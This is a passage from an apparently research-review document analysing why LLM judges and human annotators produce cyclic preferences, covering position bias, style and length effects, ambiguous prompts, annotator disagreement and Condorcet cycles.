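*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* compared averaging the results from both orders with putting each pair in a random order. For GPT-4-Turbo, averaging reduced non-transitive cases, counting near-ties, by 17% to 44%. The reduction was smallest (17%) for the three closely matched models, which had the most cycles to begin with.

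Averaging GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts over both presentation orders slightly increased its non-transitive cases. The model had strongly favoured one position on most pairs, so its verdicts in the two orders were opposite and averaged to about 50%, which is counted as a tie. Averaging removed the position bias, but the verdicts contained little other information.

The researchers also classified an instruction as consistent if the judge picked the same winner in both presentation orders for all three pairs, and as ambiguous otherwise. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, more than 96% of instructions were ambiguous. With GPT-4-Turbo and the three closely matched models, 588 of the 805 instructions were ambiguous. Strict cycles occurred in 22 of these 588 instructions (3.7%) and in one of the 217 consistent ones (0.5%).

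Responses of similar quality make a judge more sensitive to order, but they also make random slips and real trade-offs more likely to produce a cycle, so the split cannot show that position bias caused the 22 cycles. The researchers also averaged both orders before counting, so much of the position bias should have cancelled out. Similar quality could also explain their finding that non-transitive cases become more common as the judge's probabilities shift more between the two orders.

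The paper argues that position bias isn't the only cause, because some cycles remain among instructions where the judge picks the same winner in both presentation orders. This is plausible, but for the closely matched models the evidence is a single instruction. A judge choosing at random would also pick the same winner in both orders half the time, so a consistent verdict can be luck. Distinguishing a structured cycle from random error requires repeated comparisons and a statistical test.

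### Reasoning aloud and declaring ties

The same researchers tested whether better prompts for the judge would get rid of cycles. They tried six versions with GPT-4-Turbo on the three closely matched models. Some asked the judge to reason aloud before choosing, and some allowed ties. Others provided a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the instruction, which GPT-4-Turbo had written beforehand. The counts in the table are out of 805 instructions.

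| Version | Consistent in both orders | Non-transitive, with near-ties | Non-transitive, without the near-tie band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose directly | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Choose directly, with checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Reason aloud | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Reason aloud, with checklist | 268 | 177 | 52 |
| Reason aloud, ties allowed | 210 | 144 | 92 |
| Reason aloud, with checklist, ties allowed | 181 | 193 | 139 |

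The checklist alone made almost no difference. Reasoning aloud made the judge less sensitive to order, but strict cycles increased from 23 to 47. If position bias were the main cause of these cycles, their number would probably have fallen.

One possible explanation is that reasoning aloud makes a judge's probabilities more extreme, as Wang, Zhang and Choi found. When GPT-4o chose between two responses on the RewardBench benchmark, reasoning first reduced the average standard deviation of its verdict from 0.065 to 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1. After writing an argument for one response, the judge puts nearly all its probability on that response.

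This makes averaging the two orders less reliable. In the earlier example, the judge gave A 90% in one order and 40% in the other, so A won with an average of 65%. After reasoning aloud, the same judge might give A nearly 100% in one order and nearly 0% in the other. The average is then close to 50%, and tiny differences decide the winner. Reasoning may therefore leave fewer pairs that depend on order, but make the winner of each of those pairs nearly random. Consistent with this, among instructions where order mattered, the rate of strict cycles rose from 3.7% when the judge chose directly to 9.1% when it reasoned aloud.

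It would also reconcile two results that seem to conflict. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that reasoning reduces position bias, but Wang, Zhang and Choi found that it makes severe position bias more common. Both can be true if, with reasoning, fewer verdicts change with the order but the ones that change do so completely.

In the experiments by Wang, Zhang and Choi, reasoning aloud usually made judges more accurate at choosing between two responses, especially when the judges were smaller models. But the results from the two presentation orders should be combined before picking a winner. When Llama-3.1-8B reasoned aloud and could declare ties, averaging its probabilities over both orders and then choosing a verdict gave 73.1% accuracy on RewardBench. Choosing a verdict in each order and then combining the two gave 56.7%.

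The effect of allowing ties depends on whether the count includes near-ties. When the judge reasoned aloud without a checklist, allowing ties raised the count in the table's last column from 47 to 92, but slightly lowered the count that includes near-ties, from 153 to 144. The 92 probably include cases that are non-transitive only because the judge declared a tie, so the increase doesn't show that strict cycles doubled.

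The Cycle Incidence Rate, which ignores tied pairs, can point the other way. The last two rows below are the decisive and cautious instructions from the previous section, beside two others that Liu, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B:

| Instructions | Sets of four with a cycle | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed, weighted criteria; prefer a winner | 6.7% | 85.7% |
| Brief; prefer a winner | 6.3% | 84.2% |
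| Ordered criteria; prefer a winner | 5.7% | 82.0% |
| Ordered criteria; declare a tie if in doubt | 2.3% | 76.8% |

Across all four sets of judging instructions, the more accurate ones produced more cycles, so a developer who chose by cycle rate alone would have picked the least accurate set. A judge that declared every pair a tie would have no cycles on this measure, but it would be useless for choosing between responses.

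### More capable models

More capable models also produce fewer cycles, at least when choosing what to work on. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues gave each of 20 models 900 pairs of questions and asked which question in each pair it would rather answer. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The correlation between a model's score on a general capability index and its rate of cycles was −0.67.

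Position bias explains some of this correlation. The researchers showed each pair in a random order and counted cycles in the raw choices, so a model that strongly favoured one position would produce many cycles whatever it preferred. When they left out the six models with the strongest position bias, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. In a second experiment, with workplace tasks, leaving out the most biased models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero with 13 models.

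The researchers prefer the unfiltered figures because they consider a cycle incoherent whatever its source. That is reasonable for measuring how coherently a model behaves, but less helpful for deciding how to fix a judge. Judging each pair of responses in both orders can remove much of the position bias, but it does not remove a real cycle in the judge's preferences.

More capable models also had stronger preferences, with estimated win rates further from 50%. This fits the evidence that cycles concentrate among near-equal options, since a model with stronger preferences has fewer close pairs. Models that always or sometimes reason before answering had less position bias on average than models that don't. For two Quora questions that a model liked equally, the average bias corresponds to choosing the favoured position 63% of the time for models that reason and 79% for the others. The two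 groups contain different models, not the same models with and without reasoning, so the gap may reflect general capability.

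## How length, style and substance trade off within one judge

A judge that favours long or heavily formatted responses may rank responses badly, but this bias alone does not produce cycles. If length has the same weight in every comparison, it adds a fixed bonus to each response's score, and ranking responses by score cannot produce a cycle. Apart from random error and presentation order, one judge's verdicts can form a cycle only if the weight it gives to length, style or accuracy changes from pair to pair. There is strong evidence that length and style affect verdicts, but much weaker evidence that their weights change in a way that would produce cycles.

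### A constant bonus only reorders responses

Take three responses to the same prompt, with accuracy on a ten-point scale:

| Response | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 100 words |
| B | 7 | 200 words |
| C | 6 | 300 words |

Suppose responses A, B and C score 8, 7 and 6 for accuracy and are 100, 200 and 300 words long. If a judge adds half a point for every 100 words, the totals are 8.5, 8 and 7.5, and A comes first. If the judge adds two points for every 100 words, the totals are 10, 11 and 12, and C comes first. The larger bonus puts the least accurate response first, but the verdicts still form a ranking. Any bonus that depends only on the response itself also produces a ranking, even if it stops growing after 200 words or turns into a penalty.

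A constant length bonus can change the number of cycles indirectly, by moving the responses' total scores closer together or further apart. At one point per 100 words, all three responses total 9, so tiny errors decide every comparison and about 25% of such triads are cyclic by chance. A much larger or smaller bonus separates the scores and makes cycles rarer. Finding more cycles among judges with a strong length bias therefore would not prove that their weights shift.

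### Tversky's rule

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky described a way of choosing that can create cycles. The chooser decides by the most important criterion unless the difference on it is small, and then decides by a second criterion. Suppose a judge picks the more accurate response if accuracy differs by more than one point, and otherwise picks the longer one. Response A is one point more accurate than B, and B is one point more accurate than C, but C is the longest and A the shortest. The judge picks B over A and C over B because they are longer, but picks A over C because it is two points more accurate, so the three choices form a cycle.

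The rule is sensible if the judge can't measure accuracy to within a point, but small differences add up. Going from A to B and then from B to C seems to lose no accuracy at either step, but the two steps together lose two points. The judge of the boiled-egg answers in the first section behaved similarly, since one extra detail never outweighed the extra words but two did.

A cycle can arise without a sharp threshold. Suppose the judge squares the lead in accuracy, so that a one-point lead counts 1 and a two-point lead counts 4, while every 100 extra words count 1.5. B then beats A by 1.5 to 1, C beats B by 1.5 to 1, and A beats C by 4 to 3. If a two-point lead counted exactly twice as much as a one-point lead, C would beat A by 3 to 2 and the cycle would disappear.

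Yu and colleagues offer a related explanation for cycles in LLM judges. They suggest that a judge may not notice small differences in quality, much as people struggle to tell apart neighbouring shades between yellow and orange. By itself, this would produce ties rather than a strict cycle, which also requires something to settle the near-ties in the wrong direction. If chance settled them, both pairs would go the wrong way a quarter of the time, whereas under Tversky's rule length sends both the wrong way every time.

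Tversky reported that some people choose between gambles in this way, though later reanalyses of the data dispute it.

### Counting criteria

A judge can also create a cycle by picking whichever response is better on most criteria. Yu and colleagues give an example in which the criteria are rigour, vividness and richness. In the table, the scores run from 3 for the best of the three responses on a criterion to 1 for the worst.

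| Response | Rigour | Vividness | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A beats B on rigour and vividness, B beats C on rigour and richness, and C beats A on vividness and richness. A judge who added up the scores would call it a three-way tie, because each response totals 6.

The cycle appears because the majority rule ignores the size of each lead. A's two-point lead over C on rigour counts for no more than C's one-point lead on vividness, so a point of rigour is in effect worth less here than in the comparison between A and B. The cycle would remain even if A scored 10 on rigour, which would put A far ahead in total score.

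Yu and colleagues suggest that LLM judges behave like this when responses differ a lot in style, but they did not test it. The rule does produce cycles on real measurements, as Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Arrow*. They took results for 23 language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and let metrics such as accuracy and speed vote on which model is better. In formal logic, three models came out as follows:

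| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Output length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Lower is better for time and length. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

Gordienko and colleagues searched for such cycles and found at least one in 51 of the 57 subjects. This is only an analogy for a judge with several criteria, because no judge compared these models and the researchers chose to give each metric one vote. The count also exaggerates how common the cycles are, because 23 models form 1,771 groups of three, so even a rare pattern is likely to appear at least once. When the researchers tested fixed selections of models and metrics, the majority verdicts were transitive in 94% of cases, compared with 67% for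 random rankings.

With three measures of accuracy, the majority verdicts were always transitive, but with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, they were transitive only 81% of the time. If LLM judges do pick the response that wins on more criteria, we should expect cycles mainly where the criteria conflict, for example when the most accurate response is also the dullest.

### How much length and style affect verdicts

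Leaderboards were correcting for length and style by 2024. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues released a length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, which estimates how often a model would win if the two responses were equally long. Chatbot Arena, where the public votes between anonymous models, introduced a style control that adjusts ratings for length and formatting, such as headers, bold text and lists. These corrections remove an average effect, so they cannot show whether length matters more in some pairs than in others.

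*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) asked judges for an overall verdict and separate verdicts on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness. Across the models they judged, the style score correlated perfectly with the overall score, while the conciseness score correlated only weakly with it. The pattern was similar across judges, which suggests a stable preference. But the criteria may overlap, since a judge that likes a response overall may also rate its style highly.

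Newer judges treat length differently. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested seven LLM judges on pairs of correct answers to maths and science questions, one clearer than the other. GPT-4-Turbo had padded some of the answers with redundant phrases and given others an emotional tone. The judges had instructions to ignore length. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each kind of rewrite changed the share of verdicts for the rewritten answer.

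| Judge | Worse answer padded | Better answer padded | Better answer made emotional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +13 | +9 | −16 |
| GPT-4o | +2 | −4 | −61 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −4 | −19 | −77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −1 | −12 | −55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −2 | −11 | −60 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1 | −10 | −70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | −1 | −18 | −68 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, but the five judges from 2026 penalized them. The penalty may be partly justified, because the better answer's only advantage was clarity, and padding or an emotional tone can make an answer less clear.

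Padding the better answer seems to affect judges' choices far more than padding the worse one. A constant penalty for padding would produce this difference, so it isn't evidence that the weight on padding changes from pair to pair. The 2026 judges already picked the better answer 94% to 98% of the time, so padding the worse answer could hardly reduce how often they picked it.

Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each possible verdict instead of writing text. Across most of the tests, irrelevant cues changed 30% of verdicts given a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. A bonus of fixed size would produce the same pattern, because it would change the verdict only when the two answers were close. Adding an emotional tone or an invented citation to the better answer changed even confident verdicts, but a large fixed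 penalty could explain that too.

Length bias also varies between judges of the same period. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found no length bias in the judge Skywork but found it in the other three it examined. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026), which covers twelve biases, including length, found that strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet remain highly susceptible to several of them.

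### Pairwise verdicts and separate scores

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether style matters more when a judge compares two responses than when it scores each one separately. They used four open-weight judges, two Llama and two Qwen models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. For pairwise verdicts, each judge saw every pair in both orders, and the researchers combined the results.

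In the main experiment, each judge first chose between two responses to questions from MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations. A language model then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, wordier and more complex, or more flattering, and was told to keep the facts and any errors unchanged. The rewrite reversed about 35% of pairwise verdicts, but only 9% of the verdicts implied by scoring each response separately from 1 to 7. The three styles had almost the same effect.

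A second experiment used 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program could check, and asked judges to assess only whether responses followed those rules. When one response was rewritten in a different style but followed the rules equally well, judges gave both versions the same score 85% to 93% of the time when scoring them separately. When comparing the two directly, judges declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time and tended to prefer the rewritten version. An assertive tone also led judges to pick responses that broke some rules over responses that followed them all, especially when the assertive response broke only one or two of its three rules.

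These results suggest that a judge gives style more weight when it sees two responses side by side than when it scores them separately. In particular, style seems to decide the comparison when the judge finds no difference in substance, as length does in Tversky's rule. But a fixed bonus for style in every pairwise comparison would produce much the same results, since it would also settle ties and outweigh one or two broken rules. Part of the contrast with separate scores may come from the seven-point scale, which can hide a small effect of style.

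A reversed verdict is not a cycle either. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, but prefers a rewritten version of B to A. These verdicts fit the ranking "rewritten B, A, original B". A cycle would also require the judge to prefer the original B to its rewrite, and the second experiment suggests the opposite. The padding tests by Lukassen and colleagues also could not have produced a cycle. They compared the original answers with each other, and each padded answer with the other original, but never a padded answer with its own original. Without that comparison, the verdicts form no closed loop, so some set of scores can always reproduce them.

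### Do a judge's criteria shift?

Tripathi and colleagues measured intransitivity separately, without changing the style of the responses. They had two Llama 3 models judge responses from the UltraFeedback dataset and counted the samples in which A beat B and B beat C but A did not beat C. They also name a second dataset, HelpSteer2, but give no figures for it.

| Judge | Overall quality | Instruction-following only |
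|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10.8% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.6% | 6.0% |

If cycles come from trading off several criteria, a judge that considers only one should produce fewer. The rate is about a fifth lower for both models, but four fifths of the intransitivity remains, so most of it probably has another source, such as random error or presentation order. The lower rate could also mean that responses differ more clearly in instruction following than in overall quality. Some of these cases may not be strict cycles, because "A did not beat C" may include ties.

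Tripathi and colleagues also had the judges rank three responses at a time. Replacing one of the three with a different response reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of samples. If a judge used fixed weights and made no errors, the third response would not affect the order of the other two. But the paper does not report how often a judge reverses the order when it sees the same three responses again, so these reversals may be random error too.

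*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* attributes some intransitivity to position bias and the rest to the judge's "latent comparison criteria", which it does not identify. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose a more specific explanation, situational preference, in which a judge applies different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. To test this, they kept the criteria fixed by having a judge write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair.

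Each question had six answers, making 15 pairs, and the judge saw each pair in both orders. With the rubric, the share of pairs on which the judge gave conflicting verdicts in the two orders fell by 16.1%. The number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking fell by 11.0%. Feng and colleagues conclude that shifting criteria are a major cause of inconsistency.

Their figures support this conclusion for conflicts within a pair, but not for cycles. When the verdicts from the two orders conflict, at least one has to change, whatever the final ranking. On the harder version of the test, where one model wrote all six answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 3.75 conflicting pairs and 4.08 required changes per question, so conflicts within a pair accounted for at least 92% of the changes. The share was at least 89% for all thirteen judges in the main comparison.

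Applying the rubric's reductions to Gemini's figures lowers the conflicting pairs from 3.75 to 3.15 and the changes from 4.08 to 3.63. The difference between them, which comes from inconsistency between verdicts on different pairs, rises from 0.33 to 0.48. The rubric therefore seems to have made judges more consistent within each pair without making them more transitive. In the previous section's checklist experiment, a fixed list of questions did not reduce strict cycles either.

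### Linking style to cycles

Lukassen et al. and Tripathi et al. varied length and style but did not count the resulting cycles, while Feng et al. measured transitivity without varying either. To test whether trading accuracy for length causes cycles, researchers could write many triads like A, B and C in the first table, where each step gives up a little accuracy for more words, and have a judge compare all three pairs in both orders.

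The direction of the cycles would then help distinguish Tversky's rule from random error. Tversky's rule predicts that B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, and never the reverse. Independent random slips under the Bradley-Terry model produce cycles in both directions equally often, because the odds of one direction against the other are the exponential of the cycle sum, and that sum is always zero when scores determine the win rates. A constant length bonus would change the scores but not these odds. If most cycles ran in the direction that Tversky's rule predicts, a constant bonus plus random error could not explain them.

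## Ambiguous prompts and disagreement between annotators

A judge's standards can also shift because the prompt doesn't make clear what the user wants. A single annotator can produce a cycle without making a mistake by interpreting the request differently from one comparison to the next. Keeping to one interpretation, even an odd one, prevents this because it gives a single ranking. Stable differences between annotators can create a cycle only when a dataset pools their judgments.

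### One vague request with three readings

Take the prompt "Tell me about Mercury", which could mean the planet, the metal or the Roman god. Each of three responses covers one meaning in full, gives another a single sentence, and leaves out the third:

| Response | Planet | Metal | God |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full account | Nothing | One sentence |
| B | One sentence | Full account | Nothing |
| C | Nothing | One sentence | Full account |

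When a prompt asks about "Mercury", an annotator who thinks the user means the planet ranks the responses A, B, C. An annotator who thinks the user means the metal ranks them B, C, A, and one who thinks the user means the god ranks them C, A, B.

Suppose the annotator guesses the prompt's meaning from what the two responses have in common. A and B both mention the planet Mercury, and A covers it better. B and C both mention the metal, and B covers it better. C and A both mention the god, and C covers it better. So A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. This cycle would recur if the comparisons were repeated, because the annotator would interpret the prompt the same way each time they saw the same pair.

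The annotator's reading might instead vary at random from one comparison to the next. If the annotator thinks of the planet half the time and the metal half the time, B always beats C, and the other two comparisons complete a cycle a quarter of the time. Repeating the comparisons would not confirm this cycle, because A beats B half the time and C half the time. But if all three readings are equally likely, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A two-thirds of the time each, so the cycle remains when repeated comparisons are averaged.

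Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) describe annotation in similar terms in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. The annotator infers an intent from the prompt, scores each response by its value to a user with that intent, and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model. The cycle sum is therefore zero for any fixed intent. It would also be zero if the annotator scored each response by its average value over all the likely intents. Cycles become possible when the annotator assumes one intent at a time and that intent changes between comparisons.

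### What clarifying the prompt can fix

If the prompt says "the planet Mercury", the annotator ranks the responses A, B, C every time and the cycle disappears. Clarification helps less when annotators disagree about values. Suppose three annotators all know that a parent wants help telling a young child that the family dog has died. One cares most about honesty, one about comfort, and one about leaving room for the family's religious beliefs. More detail about the request may not change any of their rankings, and pooling those rankings can still produce a Condorcet cycle.

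*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes disagreement between experts who evaluated AI responses on mental health to differences in their professional frameworks and norms.

Vague prompts are common, but few have several distinct meanings. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o classify 3,580 queries from five datasets, allowing more than one label per query. GPT-4o labelled 76% open-ended, 19% subjective and 18% incomplete, but only 2% ambiguous, like "What is a transformer?" Annotators more often have to guess who is asking, why, and how much detail they want.

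The same researchers tested whether clarification helps judges agree. They added follow-up questions and answers to each query, such as whether a person asking about coffee has high blood pressure. Judges compared the same responses with or without this context. Agreement among people rose by 3 to 5 points, to between 71% and 75%, but the gains were not statistically significant. Agreement among LLM judges rose by 8 to 11 points, to between 75% and 81%.

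These percentages look high because they are the share of judgments that match the majority. Three people choosing at random between two responses would average 75%, or somewhat less if they could declare ties, so people disagreed a great deal even with context. Agreement was higher, at 79% to 82%, when one response met more of the user's stated needs than the other.

### A taxonomy of disagreement

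Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, produced the founding taxonomy of why annotators disagree in general preference data. They used two datasets:

- **MultiPref** has about 10,000 pairs of responses. Four annotators compared each pair and said whether one response was slightly better, significantly better or tied with the other.
- **HelpSteer2** has about 12,000 pairs. Three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

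A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all their preferences were slight or ties. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, at least two annotators significantly preferred opposite responses.

The researchers developed their categories on 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they applied the categories the same way. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

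| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
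| Errors | Mistakes or degenerate output in a response | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to about 160% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. The samples are small, so a share of 20% could easily be off by 10 points. The shares also depend on the prompts. Some of MultiPref's prompts come from a dataset about harmful requests, which probably explains why refusals account for a much larger share there.

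Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotator error. Their table is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Its "errors" are mistakes in the responses, which some annotators miss or consider less serious. It has no category for annotators who misread a response or clicked the wrong button. If one response is much longer than the other, a coder can attribute the disagreement to verbosity even when an annotator misread or misclicked.

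*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites the taxonomy as showing that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25% of disagreements. If that figure comes from the errors row, it does not measure how often annotators make mistakes.

If a prompt is underspecified or leaves the user's expertise unclear, a single annotator may interpret it differently from one comparison to the next and so produce a cycle. Stable tastes in length or format, and stable views about when a model should refuse, can create cycles only when several annotators' preferences are pooled. These explanations are inferences, because Zhang and colleagues counted disagreements about single pairs, not cycles. In HelpSteer2, one annotator's preferences could not form a cycle because they are derived from scores.

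Feng and colleagues measured transitivity in people, using their test with six similar answers per question. On average, 6.5 of the 30 verdicts per question would have to change to give a consistent ranking. Conflicts between the two presentation orders account for about 5 of these changes. The other 1.5 come from inconsistency between different pairs, compared with about 0.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of these inconsistencies may involve ties rather than strict cycles, and the figures do not show whether ambiguity caused them.

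### Experts and crowdworkers

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalyzed MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two experts annotated each pair. The two experts disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time. On 2,885 pairs, the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowdworkers, but the two groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

Random slips could produce as many reversals as the 9.2% reported, so that figure may not reflect a real difference between experts and crowdworkers. If all four annotators shared one ranking but each randomly flipped 20% of their choices, the two groups would pick opposite winners in 11% of the cases where both were unanimous.

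Another of Jha's results is harder to explain by slips. The two groups' majority verdicts differed about as often when the models were closely matched (48%) as when they were far apart in quality (51%), even though people should slip less when one response is clearly better. This evidence is only suggestive, because a weaker model sometimes gives the better response.

### Relabelling the same responses

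If some items are inherently divisive, annotators should disagree about them however the question is asked. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, a COMEDI workshop paper. They took 720 prompts with two responses each from an Anthropic dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Thirty-three graduate students labelled them, with two students per prompt. Each student scored the responses separately from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, chose the better of the two and said how much better it was. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

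Overall agreement was similar in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for direct choices. But the students disagreed on mostly different items in each format. The researchers called an item ambiguous if two labels were at least three points apart on a five-point scale. The sets of ambiguous items from the two formats had an overlap of 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. The overlap between the items ambiguous for people and those ambiguous for language models of up to 8 billion parameters was below 0.07.

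Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the format and the choice of annotators than on the items. Random error could also explain the result, because it would make different items look ambiguous each time. To rule it out, the students would have had to repeat the same format. The study compared people with language models, not different groups of people, and it did not vary the wording of the task.

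The students were not very consistent with themselves. The preference implied by a student's scores matched the same student's direct choice 60% of the time, while two different students made the same direct choice 59% of the time. Many mismatches involved "no preference", and reversals were less common within one student (12%) than between two (19%). Some disagreement therefore seems to reflect stable differences between people, but much of it may be variation within one person, which can cause a cycle even when different people's judgments aren't pooled.

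The effect of format may depend on the task. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts making aesthetic judgments agreed more when they compared items than when they rated them one at a time.

### Noise or signal

Researchers have long disputed whether disagreement between annotators is noise to remove or information to keep. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, survey over 110 works and trace the older view, that it is noise, to statistical models in which each item has one true label and each annotator has an error rate. In these models, disagreement is only evidence that some annotators are unreliable. Newer models instead predict how each annotator, or each group of annotators, would label an item.

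Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should first check whether a response expresses a preference at all. They would ask the same annotator again later, with different wording, in a different order, or about related items. Someone with a real preference should answer consistently. One annotator in their data scored a chatbot's neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 once and 54 another time. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the answer can seem balanced or evasive depending on what the annotator has in mind, and such a shift could cause a cycle.

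Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the consistency test can miss differences in how annotators interpret a word. One annotator might take "helpful" to mean informative, and another might take it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would pass if they stuck to their own meaning, even though they are answering different questions. The researchers recommend interviews and statistical comparisons between groups to detect this.

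Xu, Santosh and Plank defend disagreement between annotators as valuable in itself because it reflects the diversity of human values. They treat a label as an error if the reason behind it is invalid, such as carelessness or a misread instruction. Better training or clearer guidelines can reduce these errors. Annotators' explanations help to distinguish errors from real disagreement, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that no method does so reliably.

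*ToxiREX* (2026) used annotators' reasons in this way for toxic comments. Depending on the question, annotators gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments. They then reviewed their disagreements, corrected errors, and marked answers that were different but equally correct. After this review, agreement was at least 72% on every question, and most of the remaining disagreements were subjective. Preference data may differ, because two annotators who choose opposite winners can't both be right about which response is better for the same user.

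Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that whether disagreement between annotators is error or information depends on the task. Disagreement is error when annotators count how often a name appears in a document, but it is information when they identify sexist language, because they draw on their own beliefs. They suggest running a small pilot to see whether clearer instructions resolve the disagreement.

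Instructions can also create artificial agreement. Kraus and Kroll describe a study of television violence whose detailed rules produced high agreement but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

The proposed tests can give opposite results for the same cycle. The annotator who interprets "Mercury" by what the responses in each pair have in common would pass a simple retest, because they would judge each pair the same way every time. The cycle would look like a real preference on that test, but adding "the planet" to the prompt would remove it.

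## How pooling consistent raters produces cycles

Raters who never contradict themselves can still produce a cycle when a dataset pools their judgments by majority vote. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785, with an example that needs only three people and three options. How often it occurs in preference data depends on how the raters' tastes differ, and it is very hard to detect when each pair has only one label.

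### Condorcet's example

Take the parent from the previous section, who wants help telling a young child that the family dog has died. The annotators compare three responses:

- A: "Rex died. His body stopped working, and he won't wake up."
- B: "Rex died. Nothing can hurt him now, because we stop feeling anything when we die."
- C: "Rex has gone away. Your family can talk about where he is now."

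Suppose the annotators fall into three equal groups:

| What the group cares about most | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Honesty | A, B, C |
| Comfort | B, C, A |
| Room for the family's religious beliefs | C, A, B |

The honesty and religion groups prefer A to B, the honesty and comfort groups prefer B to C, and the comfort and religion groups prefer C to A. Each majority contains two thirds of the annotators, and together they form a Condorcet cycle.

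The groups don't have to be the same size. Each majority consists of everyone outside one group, so if these are the only three rankings, there is a cycle as long as every group contains less than half of the annotators. With groups of 45%, 35% and 20%, the majorities are 65%, 80% and 55%. There are six possible rankings of three responses, and Liu and colleagues estimate that about 6% of all the ways to divide a population among them produce a cycle.

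The cycles that pooling consistent raters can produce are also limited in strength. A consistent rater can agree with at most two of the three verdicts "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". The three win rates therefore add up to at most 2, and at least one of them is two thirds or lower. If all three win rates are 75%, pooling consistent rankings cannot fully explain the cycle.

### Cycles under random rankings

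The classical estimates assume that each voter picks a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. Three voters can rank three options in 216 ways. A cycle appears in 12 of them (5.6%), when the voters hold Condorcet's three rankings or each of those three reversed.

The probability rises to 8.7% with 101 voters and levels off at about 8.8%. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari, in *Condorcet Winner Probabilities*, give the exact limit for the chance that one option beats both others:

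3/4 + (3/2π) arcsin(1/3) ≈ 91.2%.

With three options and no ties, a cycle occurs whenever no option beats both others, so the remaining 8.8% is the probability of a cycle. *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* (2025) derives the same limit by a different method and explains why the limit is already very accurate for an odd number of voters.

More options make an overall winner less likely. By Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari's formulas, a large electorate has no winner 17.5% of the time with four options. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) reports a winner at least 63% of the time with seven options, which leaves up to 37% of cases without one. Cycles are more common than these no-winner rates, because with four or more options, one option can beat all the others while the others form a cycle.

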